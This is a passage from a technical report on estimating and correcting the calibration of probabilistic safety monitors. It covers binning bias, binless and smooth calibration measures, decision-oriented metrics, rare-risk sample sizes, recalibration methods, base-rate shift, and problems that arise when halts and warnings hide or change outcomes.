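Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated a perfectly calibrated image classifier a million times, with 200 cases and 15 bins each time. The binned ECE was consistently large, even though the true error was zero. They found that this bias is worst for perfectly calibrated models, because chance can only widen a bin's gap when the true gap is zero, whereas it is about as likely to shrink a large gap as to widen it.

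The bias can also lead developers to choose the wrong recalibration method. For ten image classifiers, Roelofs and colleagues compared the method that scored best on each measure with the one that scored best according to a curve fitted to the data. The two methods matched for three classifiers with the standard ECE and for seven with the researchers' own measure, which puts equal numbers of cases in each bin and uses as many bins as possible while the observed frequencies still rise with the estimates.

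This bias is larger for small groups. If a calibrated monitor reports about 0.90 for 10,000 daytime episodes and 100 night-time ones, then with one bin per group, the measured error averages 0.0024 by day and 0.024 by night. An auditor could wrongly conclude that the monitor is ten times worse at night. *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries* (2026) warns about such subgroup comparisons. Its corrections remove much of the bias when it is large, but can make the estimate slightly less accurate when the bias is small.

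Kipnis (2026), in *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing*, works out how many bins a test can afford. The setting is a little different, because the program forecasts a whole distribution for a quantity such as a robot's stopping distance. If the forecasts are calibrated, each outcome is equally likely to fall at any percentile of its forecast distribution. To detect a total deviation ε from this even spread, with the chances of a false alarm and of a miss adding up to at most R, the number of bins can be at most

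n²ε⁴ / (8z²),

where z is the point that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability R/2. In Kipnis's example, n = 5,000, ε = 0.127 and R = 0.1, which allows 303 bins. The errors there swing from positive to negative and back 50 times across the range, so a few dozen wide bins would hide them. If the deviation were half as large, the same data would support only about 19 bins, too few to reveal those alternating errors. No choice of bins would then give a test that reliable.

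### Estimates without bins

If a monitor can report any value in some range, no method can estimate its calibration error reliably without further assumptions. Suppose every report is close to 0.90 and no two are the same. In one world, each episode has a 90 percent chance of ending safely. In another, the exact value reported determines the outcome, and episodes always end safely for 90 percent of the possible values, which are finely scattered across the range. The records from the two worlds look alike, but the average squared gap between report and true frequency is 0 in the first and about 0.09 in the second, so any estimate must be off by at least 0.045 in one of them. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) states the general result that, near a report of c, the unavoidable error is at least c(1 − c)/2, however many cases there are.

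The second world is contrived. In practice, the frequency of safe endings usually changes gradually with the report, so neighbouring cases carry information about each other. Chatterjee and Barber use this in a measure called rankECE, which sorts the cases by report, multiplies each error Y − p̂ by the next one in the list, and averages the products. If two independent cases have the same report p and a true frequency of q, the expected product is

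E[(Y − p)(Y′ − p)] = (q − p)²,

which is the squared gap. Chance errors cancel because they are as likely to produce a negative product as the other products require. On average, rankECE never exceeds the true squared error, and it is zero only for a calibrated predictor.

RankECE still needs a lot of data. For a calibrated monitor with reports near 0.90 and 10,000 cases, the typical chance error in rankECE is about 0.0009, which equals the squared error of a monitor whose every report is off by 0.03.

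Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, estimate the ordinary, unsquared calibration error by fitting a correction on four-fifths of the cases and applying it to the rest. If the correction lowers a predicted probability p̂, they count p̂ − Y, where Y is the outcome. If it raises p̂, they count Y − p̂. They repeat this for each fifth and average the results. If the correction always moves predictions in the right direction, the average equals the true error apart from chance, and moves in the wrong direction reduce it. The size of the correction doesn't matter, so even a crude one can work well.

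They tested this on the predictions of 176 real two-outcome classifiers, drawing new outcomes from known probabilities. The default version typically recovered 84 percent of the true error. Versions of the method overestimated the error in 13 to 34 percent of trials, compared with 69 to 98 percent for most methods that fit and measure on the same cases. The median true error was 0.012, smaller than the error that chance produced with ten bins in the earlier example. Because the estimate tends to be too low, it is useful for finding poorly calibrated monitors but can't confirm that a monitor is well calibrated.

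Berta and colleagues also separate overconfidence from underconfidence. They define both relative to the outcome the model considers more likely, which can mislead a reader interested in safety. If a monitor reports a 0.10 chance of safety for cases that end safely 20 percent of the time, it understates safety, but it is overconfident by their definition because it assigns too high a probability to "unsafe".

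Their theorem also allows a split by safety itself. With q as the true frequency at each report, the two parts are

overstated safety = E[max(p̂ − q, 0)] and
understated safety = E[max(q − p̂, 0)].

These two quantities add up to the ECE. To estimate the first, an operator sums p̂ − Y over only the held-out cases whose reports the correction lowers, then divides by the total number of held-out cases. For monitor B, the true values are 0.042 and 0. A monitor with these values reversed would have the same ECE but would cause unnecessary halts and no unexpected failures.

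### Distance from calibration

The ECE can also jump when the reports barely change. Suppose a monitor reports a 0.50 probability of safety for each of two cases, one safe and one unsafe. It is calibrated, with an ECE of zero. If it instead reports 0.51 for the safe case and 0.49 for the unsafe one, its ECE rises to 0.49, although the new reports are more informative. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration*, by Błasiok and colleagues, uses a version of this example and notes that bins of equal width don't solve the problem. An odd number of bins puts both reports in the middle bin and gives an error of zero, while an even number puts a boundary at 0.50 and gives an error of 0.49.

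One proposed measure, the distance from calibration, is how far the reports would have to move on average to become calibrated. It is the smallest average of |p̂ − g| over all calibrated predictors g for the same cases. In the example it is 0.01, because moving both reports to 0.50 makes them calibrated.

The distance from calibration depends on which cases a predictor could tell apart, and a list of reports and outcomes doesn't contain that information. Błasiok and colleagues therefore define a lower distance, the smallest value consistent with the list. The true distance is at least this large and at most four times its square root. If the lower distance is 0.0001, the true distance could be as high as 0.04. They prove that no measure based only on reports and outcomes can narrow this range substantially.

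The lower distance is closely related to the smooth calibration error, which is

smCE = max E[w(p̂)(Y − p̂)],

where the maximum is over all weight functions w with values between −1 and 1 that never change by more than the report does. If the weights could change freely, each error would get whichever sign made it count as positive, and the result would be the ECE. Here, nearby reports must have similar weights. In the example, the weights at 0.49 and 0.51 can differ by at most 0.02, so the smooth calibration error is 0.5 × 0.49 × 0.02 = 0.0049. In general,

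½ × lower distance ≤ smCE ≤ 2 × lower distance.

These measures all equal 0.042 for monitor B. Its average report is 0.914 and its base rate is 0.872. A calibrated predictor's average report equals the base rate, so calibrating the monitor requires changing its reports by at least 0.042 on average. Replacing each report with its observed frequency changes them by exactly that much. The smooth calibration error reaches 0.042 with a weight of −1 on every report. The measures differ only when a predictor overstates safety at some reports and understates it at others.

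Developers who keep using bins can add the bin width to the binned ECE. Błasiok and colleagues prove that, apart from sampling error, the total is an upper bound on the distance from calibration. With ten bins of width 0.1, a binned ECE of 0.02 guarantees only that the distance is at most 0.12.

### Measures that protect decisions

A small distance from calibration doesn't guarantee good decisions. In *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making*, Hartline, Wu and Yang (2025) describe a forecaster who gives a 50.01 percent chance of rain on every dry day and a 49.99 percent chance on every wet day. These forecasts are within 0.01 percentage points of calibrated ones, but someone who takes an umbrella only when the forecast is above 50 percent will be wrong every day.

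The same thing can happen at a safety threshold. Suppose a halt counts as a loss of 1 and a failure as a loss of 50, so the operator runs an episode only if its reported probability of ending safely is above 0.98. A monitor reports 0.981 for 1,000 episodes, of which 960 would end safely if run, and 0.979 for another 1,000, which would all end safely. The distance from calibration is only 0.001, because changing every report to 0.98 would make the monitor calibrated. The operator runs the first group and halts the second, for a total loss of 2,000 + 1,000 = 3,000. Halting every episode would have given a loss of 2,000.

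In *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025) call a measure testable if people can estimate it from a finite sample, and actionable if a low value protects those who act on the forecasts. The distance from calibration is testable but not actionable. The ECE is actionable but not testable, and so is the calibration decision loss, which is the most that any user with bounded payoffs can lose by trusting the forecasts. Bairaktari and colleagues prove that no measure can have both properties if users take the best action for the exact probability forecast.

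One way around this is to protect users against fewer kinds of mistake. The cutoff calibration error of Rossellini and colleagues is the largest value of

|E[(Y − p̂) · 1(p̂ is in I)]|

over all intervals I, where 1(·) is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. It is testable. It also limits how much a user could gain by correcting the reports without changing their order. In the last example it is 0.0105, ten times the distance from calibration, because an interval can contain 0.981 and exclude 0.979.

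Rossellini and colleagues argue that corrections which reverse the order of the predictions are an unrealistic standard, since nobody would take an umbrella only when the chance of rain is between 20 and 50 percent. But the best correction in the example reverses the order by running the episodes at 0.979 and halting those at 0.981. An operator who noticed this pattern in a long record should act on it.

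Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making*, determine which sets of corrections make the decision loss testable. The loss is testable if the corrections must preserve the order of the predictions, or if they can cross any given threshold only a limited number of times. It is not testable if the corrections only have to change gradually, even though gradual weights make the smooth calibration error testable. A gradual correction can still cross a user's threshold repeatedly, and each crossing changes the user's action.

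Hartline and colleagues instead change how people use the reports. They add random noise to them, so that nearly equal reports lead to nearly the same mix of actions. In the last example, noise of up to 0.03 in either direction would make the operator halt about half of each group. His expected cost would fall from 3,000 to about 2,030, close to the cost of having no monitor. If the distance from calibration is ε, suitable noise reduces both the ECE and the decision loss to the order of √ε, and no method that adjusts reports one at a time can do better in general.

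*The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2026) extends the guarantee to comparisons with any nearby predictor, calibrated or not, after someone has added noise to that predictor's reports and corrected them in any way. The bound still scales with the square root of the smooth calibration error, so an error of 0.0001 gives a bound on the order of 0.01.

Bairaktari and colleagues avoid the square root with a measure called soft-binned calibration decision loss. The user randomly rounds each report up or down to a multiple of 1/m, keeping its average unchanged, and then acts on the rounded value. The measure uses a value of m that balances the rounding error against the decision loss. If the measure equals α, no user with payoffs between 0 and 1 has a swap regret above 4α, whatever replacements the user considers.

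The error in estimating the new measure from T cases shrinks like 1/√T, apart from logarithmic factors, compared with 1/T^(1/3) for binned ECE. Because of the logarithmic factors, the new guarantee would become better only after tens of millions of cases if the unknown constants were equal. In the experiments of Bairaktari and colleagues, however, the new measure varied less from sample to sample than the others in most settings.

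### How many cases does a rare failure need?

Suppose a monitor reports a 0.999 probability of safety, and an operator wants 95 percent confidence that the risk is no more than 0.001. If the risk were exactly 0.001, the probability of seeing no failures in n independent cases would be 0.999ⁿ. He needs this to be at most 0.05, so

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995.

He therefore needs about 3,000 cases without a failure. For any small risk r, the number is about 3/r. If one failure occurs, he needs about 4,700 cases in all, and if two occur, about 6,300.

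Even a good monitor can fail this test. If the true risk is 0.0005, half of what the operator will accept, the chance of seeing 3,000 cases without a failure is only 22 percent. The monitor must also have reported about 0.999 in all 3,000 cases. If it does so in one episode out of ten, the operator has to watch 30,000 episodes, and more to get separate assurance for day and night. The cases must also be independent, so 3,000 robots with the same new braking software would not qualify.

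Monitor A's record is too short to check even a predicted risk of 1 percent. Six failures in 600 episodes give a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.4 to 2.2 percent. This interval includes 2 percent, the risk above which an operator should halt if a failure is 50 times as bad as a halt.

Summaries of calibration error are little help when risks are small. Suppose a monitor reports a risk of 0.001 in every case, but the true risk is 0.01. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.009, which looks excellent, yet failures are ten times as common as it predicts. If a halt does 1 unit of harm and a failure does 500, the operator expects proceeding to do an average of 0.5 units of harm per case and so chooses it over halting, but it actually does an average of 5.

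Using more bins doesn't solve this. Splitting 3,000 cases evenly into 15 bins puts 200 in each. At a risk of 0.001, the expected number of failures per bin is 0.2, so most bins will have no failures whether the risk is 0.001 or half that.

The guarantees for decision makers are also too loose here, because they measure losses as a fraction of the worst possible loss. If a failure is 1,000 times as bad as a halt, a bound of 0.01 allows a loss equal to 10 halts per case. Rounding also causes unnecessary halts. If the soft-binned loss is 0.01, the user rounds to multiples of 1/128, so a report of 0.999 becomes either 1 or 0.992. An operator with a threshold of 0.998 would then halt about one in eight of these cases, even though 0.999 is above the threshold.

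### Scoring estimates of very small risks

Language models answer so many requests that even a one-in-a-million failure can matter. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a way to score an estimate r̂ of a rare event's true probability r.

Squared error suits this task badly. If r is one in a million, an estimate ten times too high is off by nine in a million, while an estimate ten times too low is off by only 0.9 in a million. After squaring, the first error counts 100 times as much as the second, although the second is usually the more dangerous. The score that Parulekar and Liu propose, the Shifted-Power Bregman loss, is

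∫ (t − r)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, integrated from r to r̂.

The factor (t + ε)^(−α) gives more weight to errors near zero, and a larger α increases that weight. The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is exactly zero. To compare events of different rarity, they multiply the loss by r^(α − 2), so that a tenfold error counts about the same whether the risk is one in a hundred thousand or one in a billion. Ignoring ε, the costs of a tenfold error are:

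| α | Estimate ten times too high | Estimate ten times too low |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (half the squared error) | 40.5 | 0.405 |
| 1.5 | 2.96 | 2.96 |
| 2 (Itakura–Saito loss) | 1.40 | 6.70 |

At α = 1.5 the two errors are penalized equally, and at α = 2 the penalty for the underestimate is almost five times as large. Another setting, γ, gives extra weight to the rarest events. With γ = 1, an event that is ten times rarer counts ten times as much. Whatever the settings, the true risk still gets the best score, so an estimator can't improve its score by exaggerating.

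Parulekar and Liu tried the score on three small language models with one, two and four layers. The rare event was a random input making a particular token (a word or piece of a word) the model's most likely next output. The probability of this event ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000. Methods that searched for inputs producing the token often found none and returned an estimate of zero, which makes the Itakura–Saito loss infinite unless someone adjusts the estimates first.

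Two other methods work with the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. The older one, quadratic logit decomposition, splits each recorded set of activations into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs, treating the two parts as independent. This turns n samples into n² but tends to overestimate the risk. Parulekar and Liu's method breaks the rare event into a chain of more common steps and multiplies their probabilities. For example, six steps with a probability of one in ten each would give a probability of one in a million.

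With α = 1.5, the new method scored best on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with the older one on the two-layer model. With α = 2, the older method scored best because its overestimates avoided the heavy penalty for understating risk. Before choosing an estimator, a developer therefore has to decide how much worse it is to understate a risk than to overstate it.

Computing the score requires the true risk, which the benchmark measured on more than four billion random inputs per distribution. This is feasible for a single token from a tiny model, but nobody has such a figure for a harmful action by a large model. The score can therefore help developers choose a method on small test problems, but it can't check the method's estimate for a large model.

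## How are scores turned into calibrated probabilities, and when does that fail?

Developers fit most safety predictors to past cases by minimizing the log loss (the average logarithmic score) or the Brier score. Both scores are proper, so the true probabilities have the lowest expected loss of any estimates. But fitting compares only the estimates that one kind of model can produce, using a limited number of cases. Either limit can leave the fitted model miscalibrated.

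### Why proper losses can give miscalibrated estimates

*When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the first limit with logistic regression, which passes a weighted sum of the inputs through the S-shaped function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). In the paper's example, adapted here to safety, half of all cases end safely. A sensor reading x is equally likely to fall anywhere from −1 to 3 in cases that end safely, and anywhere from −3 to 1 in cases that end badly. A reading between −1 and 1 therefore means a 50 percent chance of safety, and a reading above 1 means certain safety.

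The best-fitting logistic curve is about σ(1.45x), where x is the reading. It gives a probability of 0.70 at a reading of 0.58, where half the cases end safely, and 0.90 at a reading of 1.5, where all of them end safely. A constant prediction of 0.50 is also a logistic curve and is perfectly calibrated, but it has a higher loss.

Large neural networks have the opposite problem, because they can fit the training cases too closely. *Calibration in Deep Learning* (Wang, 2023) explains that once a network classifies every training case correctly, it can still lower its log loss by pushing its estimates towards 0 and 1. Some of those extreme estimates turn out wrong on new cases. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reports that the calibration of neural networks got worse even as their classification errors fell. Wang adds that a model can become too confident about the more common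 class, which in safety data is usually "safe".

### When training alone is enough

Błasiok and colleagues also show that, for a strictly proper loss, a predictor is perfectly calibrated if and only if no relabelling of its reports would lower its expected loss. As in the proof about swap regret, this is because replacing a miscalibrated report with the observed frequency lowers the loss. Training therefore only has to find a predictor that relabelling can't improve, even if its reports aren't the true probabilities.

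They extend this to predictors that are nearly calibrated. Let G be the most that relabelling could lower the Brier score, if the size of the correction never changes by more than the report does. Then

smCE² ≤ G ≤ 2 × smCE,

where smCE is the smooth calibration error. For monitor B, smCE is 0.042 and G is 0.0032, which lies between 0.0018 and 0.084 as the theorem requires.

A neural network could carry out such a relabelling with a few extra layers, so long training may leave little for relabelling to gain. Logistic regression cannot do this, because its output always follows the same curve. Training a network, however, lowers the loss on the training cases, while calibration depends on the loss on new ones. Błasiok and colleagues suggest that this difference explains why older image classifiers, which fitted small data sets almost perfectly, were poorly calibrated, while many newer models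 trained on huge data sets are well calibrated. Their explanation is heuristic, not a theorem about how networks train.

Fujisawa and Futami (2025), in *L2-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error*, prove a guarantee for training on n cases with a penalty on complex models. With probability at least 1 − δ,

smCE ≤ √(λ + e) + 6R + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

Here λ is the weight of the penalty, e is how far training stopped short of the best possible fit, and R measures how well this kind of model could fit pure noise. The guarantee assumes that any gradual relabelling of a model's reports gives another model of the same kind. Fujisawa and Futami prove that this assumption holds for one flexible curve-fitting method with a single input but fails for the same method with several inputs, where they have only a guarantee that tightens more slowly as training cases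 are added. Even with a single input, their limit on the middle term is more than 12/√n for n training cases, so the bound stays above 0.01 until n is about 1.4 million. Most developers therefore still have to check calibration on new cases and correct it if necessary.

### Four ways to recalibrate

To recalibrate a predictor, a developer freezes it, collects held-out cases with known outcomes, and fits a function g that turns each report p̂ into a new one, g(p̂). The training cases won't do, because an overfitted predictor looks more accurate on them than it is. The formulas below follow Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *CalArena*, who compared dozens of methods. Some of them use the log-odds of the report,

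s = ln(p̂/(1 − p̂)),

which σ turns back into a probability.

Histogram binning divides the range from 0 to 1 into bins and replaces every report in a bin with the share of held-out cases in that bin that ended safely. It assumes nothing about the shape of the error, but every bin needs enough cases. If the true frequency in a bin is 0.97, the typical chance error is 0.7 percentage points with 600 cases and 2.2 points with 60. Binning doesn't preserve the ranking of cases, because all the cases in a bin get the same report, and a bin of higher original reports can get a lower new report than a bin of lower ones.

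Isotonic regression finds the non-decreasing function g with the lowest Brier score on the held-out cases. It sorts the cases by report and starts with each distinct report as its own block. Whenever a block has a higher share of safe endings than the next one up, the algorithm merges the two and gives them their pooled share. Suppose reports of 0.80, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95 each cover 100 cases, of which 78, 88, 84 and 93 end safely. The middle two shares are out of order, so their blocks merge, and the new reports are 0.78, 0.86, 0.86 and 0.93.

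Isotonic regression assumes that a higher report never means a lower chance of safety, so it never reverses the order of two cases, though it can give them the same probability. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) notes that it can correct any distortion that keeps the cases in order, but overfits more easily than Platt scaling. This is a particular danger when failures are rare. Isotonic regression assigns a probability of 1 to every report above the highest one that was followed by a failure in the held-out cases, and an operator who trusts that probability will never halt in those cases.

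Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve with two parameters,

g(p̂) = σ(αs + β),

choosing α and β to minimize the log loss on the held-out cases. With only two numbers to estimate, it needs far less data than the first two methods. It assumes that the log-odds of safety are a straight-line function of s, which holds if s has a normal distribution with the same variance among safe and unsafe cases. It preserves the ranking exactly as long as α is positive. Developers of safety monitors can also weight the fit towards caution.

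Temperature scaling has a single parameter, T:

g(p̂) = σ(s/T).

A T above 1 moves every report towards 0.50, and a T below 1 moves it away. With T = 2, a report of 0.99 becomes 0.91. The ranking never changes, and the method needs the least data of all because it fits only one parameter. But it assumes that the predictor's only fault is overconfidence or underconfidence, in the same proportion everywhere. It can't change a report of 0.50, even if 80 percent of those cases end safely.

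### Recalibrating monitor B

Suppose monitor B's 1,000 episodes are the held-out cases. Histogram binning with a separate bin for each reported value gives the observed frequencies. Isotonic regression gives the same result, because the frequencies already rise with the reports. Platt scaling fits best with α = 0.75 and β = −0.13, and temperature scaling fits best with a temperature of 1.40.

| Original report | Episodes | Binning or isotonic | Platt scaling | Temperature scaling |
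|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 600 | 0.970 | 0.965 | 0.964 |
| 0.90 | 300 | 0.800 | 0.821 | 0.827 |
| 0.50 | 100 | 0.500 | 0.468 | 0.500 |

No Platt scaling or temperature scaling curve passes through all three frequencies exactly. With more data, binning would be more accurate here, but with 30 episodes at 0.90 instead of 300, chance could easily give binning a larger error than the curves have.

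When a failure is 50 times as bad as a halt, the operator needs a report of 0.98 to let an episode continue. All the corrected reports are below that, so he halts every episode with each of the four methods, as he did with the calibrated counterpart.

He learns nothing new about any individual episode from the correction. Among the 600 reported at 0.99, he still can't tell the 18 that will fail from the other 582. With binning, the Brier score falls from 0.0937 to 0.0905, while resolution stays at 0.0212.

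Recalibration can't raise resolution, but it can lower it by assigning the same probability to cases with different frequencies. Berta and colleagues therefore judge each method by how much it lowers the Brier score on new cases, which accounts for any such loss. In nearly 2,000 experiments, smooth curves beat methods based on bins. Binning did well on expected calibration error but often made the Brier score worse. For predictions with two outcomes, Platt scaling was among the best methods, but only when applied to log-odds. A common software version, which applies the curve directly to the probabilities, made the classical models for tabular data worse. On those models, no method consistently improved on the original predictions.

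Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026), in *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, also found that recalibration can make probability estimates worse. Across 21 kinds of classifier, Platt scaling lowered the log loss by 9.75 percent on average, but it helped in only half of the individual comparisons. The strongest models often got worse, perhaps partly because recalibration held out cases that they could have trained on.

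Isotonic regression lowered the Brier score in their tests but slightly raised the log loss, probably because the log loss penalizes wrong predictions of 0 or 1 so severely. Venn–Abers prediction, which lowered the log loss most, moves such predictions away from 0 and 1. It runs isotonic regression twice for each new case, once with the case labeled safe and once with it labeled unsafe. If the results are 0.97 and 1, respectively, it reports 1/(1 − 0.97 + 1), or about 0.971.

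The best calibration method also depends on how the developer trained the predictor. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) studies models that predict which customers will leave a phone company and were trained with extra weight on the rarer outcome. Isotonic regression worked best on four of the five models, and temperature scaling failed. Extra weight on one outcome shifts all the odds in one direction, and temperature scaling can't reverse that shift.

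### When the base rate changes

Recalibration relies on new cases resembling the held-out ones. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reports that, after temperature scaling, calibration error rose under distribution shift for every image classifier tested.

If only the base rate changes, a simple correction is enough. Bayes' rule for a case with features x is

P(E | x)/P(not E | x) = [P(x | E)/P(x | not E)] × [P(E)/P(not E)].

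The first factor on the right compares how common these features are among safe and unsafe cases. The second is the base-rate odds. If the safe cases still look like the old safe cases, and the unsafe ones like the old unsafe ones, only the second factor changes. With b for the old base rate and b′ for the new one,

new odds = old odds × [b′/(1 − b′)] / [b/(1 − b)].

Suppose a monitor's report of 0.90 is calibrated at a site where 90 percent of cases are safe, and the monitor moves to a site where half are. The original odds are 9, and the base-rate odds fall from 9 to 1, so the corrected odds are 9 × 1/9 = 1, which is a probability of 0.50. The corrected report equals the new base rate because the original report equaled the old one.

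On the log-odds scale, the correction adds the same constant to every report, so it is Platt scaling with α = 1. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) shows that even the best possible classifier needs this correction when the base rate changes, and that it can restore almost perfect calibration. The correction also helps models trained on artificially balanced data, which Flores and colleagues say is common in medicine. If a model trained on equal numbers of safe and unsafe cases reports a 0.50 probability that a case is safe, and 99 percent of cases in use are safe, the correct report is 0.99.

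The correction fails if the mix of cases within each class changes too. Suppose monitors A and B are the same program on a dry floor and a wet one. The base rate falls from 0.914 to 0.872, so the correction multiplies the odds by 0.64. It turns a report of 0.99 into 0.984, although the true frequency on the wet floor is 0.97. The operator's threshold is 0.98, so he still runs the 600 episodes with this report, which he should halt. On the dry floor, 6 of the 86 failures, or 7 percent, followed a report of 0.99. On the wet floor, 18 of 128 did, or 14 percent, because the wet floor causes more failures that can't be predicted from the camera image. A change in the base rate alone would have left that percentage the same.

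An operator often doesn't know the new base rate either. *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (2025) belongs to a line of work that estimates it from the classifier's outputs, assuming that the mix of cases within each class stays the same. Here such a method would detect no change in the base rate, because the monitor gives its three reports equally often on both floors.

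Flores and colleagues explain that the assumption is reasonable when the outcome causes the evidence. A disease causes its symptoms, so sick patients may have the same symptoms even where the disease is more common. A wet floor, however, helps cause the crash. If the water were visible in the images, a monitor that gave the true crash probability for every image would stay correct even as wet floors became more common. *Shift Happens* (2021) calls this kind of change covariate shift and warns that an imperfect classifier can still do badly under it. The surest remedy is to recalibrate on outcomes from the new site, although some robot monitors instead use conformal bounds (error limits derived from held-out cases) and adapt during use.

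### Halting hides the outcome

The operator can't recalibrate on outcomes he never sees. If he halts every episode because he now reads monitor B's 0.99 as 0.97, he will never be able to tell from the record that someone has dried the floor.

E should be the event that a case ends safely *if the system proceeds*, because the threshold rule needs the probability of that event. Suppose a developer instead predicts whether a case ends safely under the current rules, including halts. Dangerous cases that the operator always halts then count as safe, and the monitor learns to give them a high probability of safety. An operator who relies on that probability will let the robot run into the danger that the halts had prevented.

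With E defined this way, the outcome of every halted case is missing. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes it in bail decisions, where courts want to predict whether a defendant would return for trial if released but can't observe this for defendants who stay in jail. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) finds the same problem in predicting neurological recovery, where treatment decisions determine which patients' recovery can be observed. It uses expert judgements of how the uncertain cases would have turned out, but these are an imperfect substitute for observed outcomes.

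The episodes that run can give a misleading estimate of how often episodes would end safely. Suppose a supervisor watches the 300 wet-floor episodes with a report of 0.90, of which 60 would fail if none were stopped. He stops 100 because he sees a puddle, and 50 of those would have failed. Of the 200 that run, 190 end safely, so the observed frequency is 95 percent when the true one is 80 percent. Without further assumptions about the 100 stopped episodes, we can conclude only that between 190 and 290 of the 300 would have ended safely, or 63 to 97 percent.

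De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, warn that standard corrections for biased samples often fail here, even if the data include everything the decision makers saw. These corrections give extra weight to observed cases that resemble the missing ones, and there are no such cases if the operator halts everything below a fixed threshold.

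Retraining only on accepted cases can make the problem worse. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove that it can move a model as far from its best setting as the allowed range permits. In a version of their example adapted to robots, every trip would end safely, with 90 percent of trips using the left aisle and 10 percent the right. The model estimates the probability of safety as σ(θ) for the right aisle and σ(−θ) for the left, with θ between 0 and 5, and the operator allows trips with an estimate of at least 0.50. Fitting the model to all trips would give θ = 0. But if θ starts even slightly above 0, the left aisle's estimate falls below 0.50 and only trips in the right aisle run. Those trips all end safely, so retraining raises θ to 5, and the model then gives the left aisle a 0.7 percent chance of safety.

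Valdrighi and colleagues propose setting upper and lower limits on the probability for each unobserved case and training against the worst case within those limits. In simulated lending, this did almost as well as training with every outcome known. The method's guarantee weakens as the limits widen or the share of rejected cases grows.

Another approach uses differences between decision makers. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) discusses studies that treat the assignment of judges to cases as a natural experiment. Similarly, if supervisors are on duty at random, we can observe some outcomes under a lenient supervisor that we would not see under a strict one.

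Random audits deal with the problem more directly. The operator runs a small random share of the cases that he would otherwise halt. If π is the known probability that he runs a case, he can estimate the frequency of safety at each report by

Σ (Y/π) / Σ (1/π), summed over the cases with that report that ran.

Each audited case then represents all the halted cases like it. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact answers when two conditions hold. Given the recorded information, the choice of which outcomes to reveal must not depend on the outcomes, and every kind of case must have some chance of being observed. Random audits meet both conditions by design, as long as nobody overrides the audits.

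Audits can add substantially to the operator's loss. With monitor A and a threshold of 0.98, he halts 400 episodes. If he audits 5 percent of them, he runs 15 episodes at 0.90 and 5 at 0.50, and expects 4 failures. This raises his total loss from 700 to 880, and the estimate at 0.90 still has a typical error of 8 percentage points. Reducing that error to 2 points would take 15 such records and add 2,700 to his loss. If a failure could injure someone, he would have to audit on a test track or in simulation, where the cases may differ from real ones. Developers of language models can audit more easily by sampling the rest of a halted reply without showing it to anyone.

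### Warnings that change the outcome

A milder response than a halt, such as slowing the robot, still leaves an outcome to observe, but the monitor predicted the outcome without that response. Suppose the operator slows the robot in monitor A's 100 episodes at 0.50, which prevents 40 of the 50 failures. Now 90 percent of the episodes end safely, so the monitor looks badly miscalibrated, even though 0.50 was correct for full speed. If a developer "corrects" 0.50 to 0.90, the operator may stop slowing the robot, and the 40 failures will return.

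*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* simulates this effect with a published hospital model. The simulation changes the records as if doctors had treated some of the patients the model flagged and the treatment had sometimes worked. The model's measured AUC fell substantially as treatment became more frequent and more effective, although the model had not changed. A hospital might then abandon a model because its predictions had led to effective treatment. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* describes a related difficulty in developing a new version of a Scottish score for emergency hospital admissions. Family doctors could already see the previous version's scores and might have acted on them.

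Comparing warnings that staff acted on with ones they ignored doesn't solve the problem. The systematic review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* discusses a warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. After statistical adjustment, hospital deaths were 18.7 percent lower among patients whose alerts staff confirmed within three hours. But staff may respond faster on well-staffed shifts or to patients who are more obviously ill, and staffing and severity of illness also affect survival.

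A harmful response to a prediction can also make the predictor look good. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy only to the cancer patients with the best predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumors have worse predicted survival, so they lose the treatment, although they would have benefited most from it. They die sooner, so the model separates long survivors from short ones even better than before.

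Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove, for a simple case, that if a model is calibrated both before and after doctors start to use it, its use made no difference to outcomes. In this case there are two groups of patients, doctors previously treated everyone or no one, and the model leads them to treat only one group. If each group's prediction matches its outcomes both before and after, those outcomes can't have changed, so either the group's treatment stayed the same or changing it had no effect. With more groups, the result may not hold, because improvements and harms among patients with the same prediction could cancel out.

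The theorem concerns the outcomes that actually occur. A calibrated safety monitor can still be useful, because it can stay calibrated for what would happen if the system proceeded normally while its warnings prevent many failures. The operator can check that calibration only by sometimes ignoring randomly chosen warnings.

Even a random audit has a gap if people respond to the displayed number itself. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) models an event that becomes less predictable when the forecast is extreme. If the forecast is p̂ and the probability without any forecast is p, the event occurs with probability

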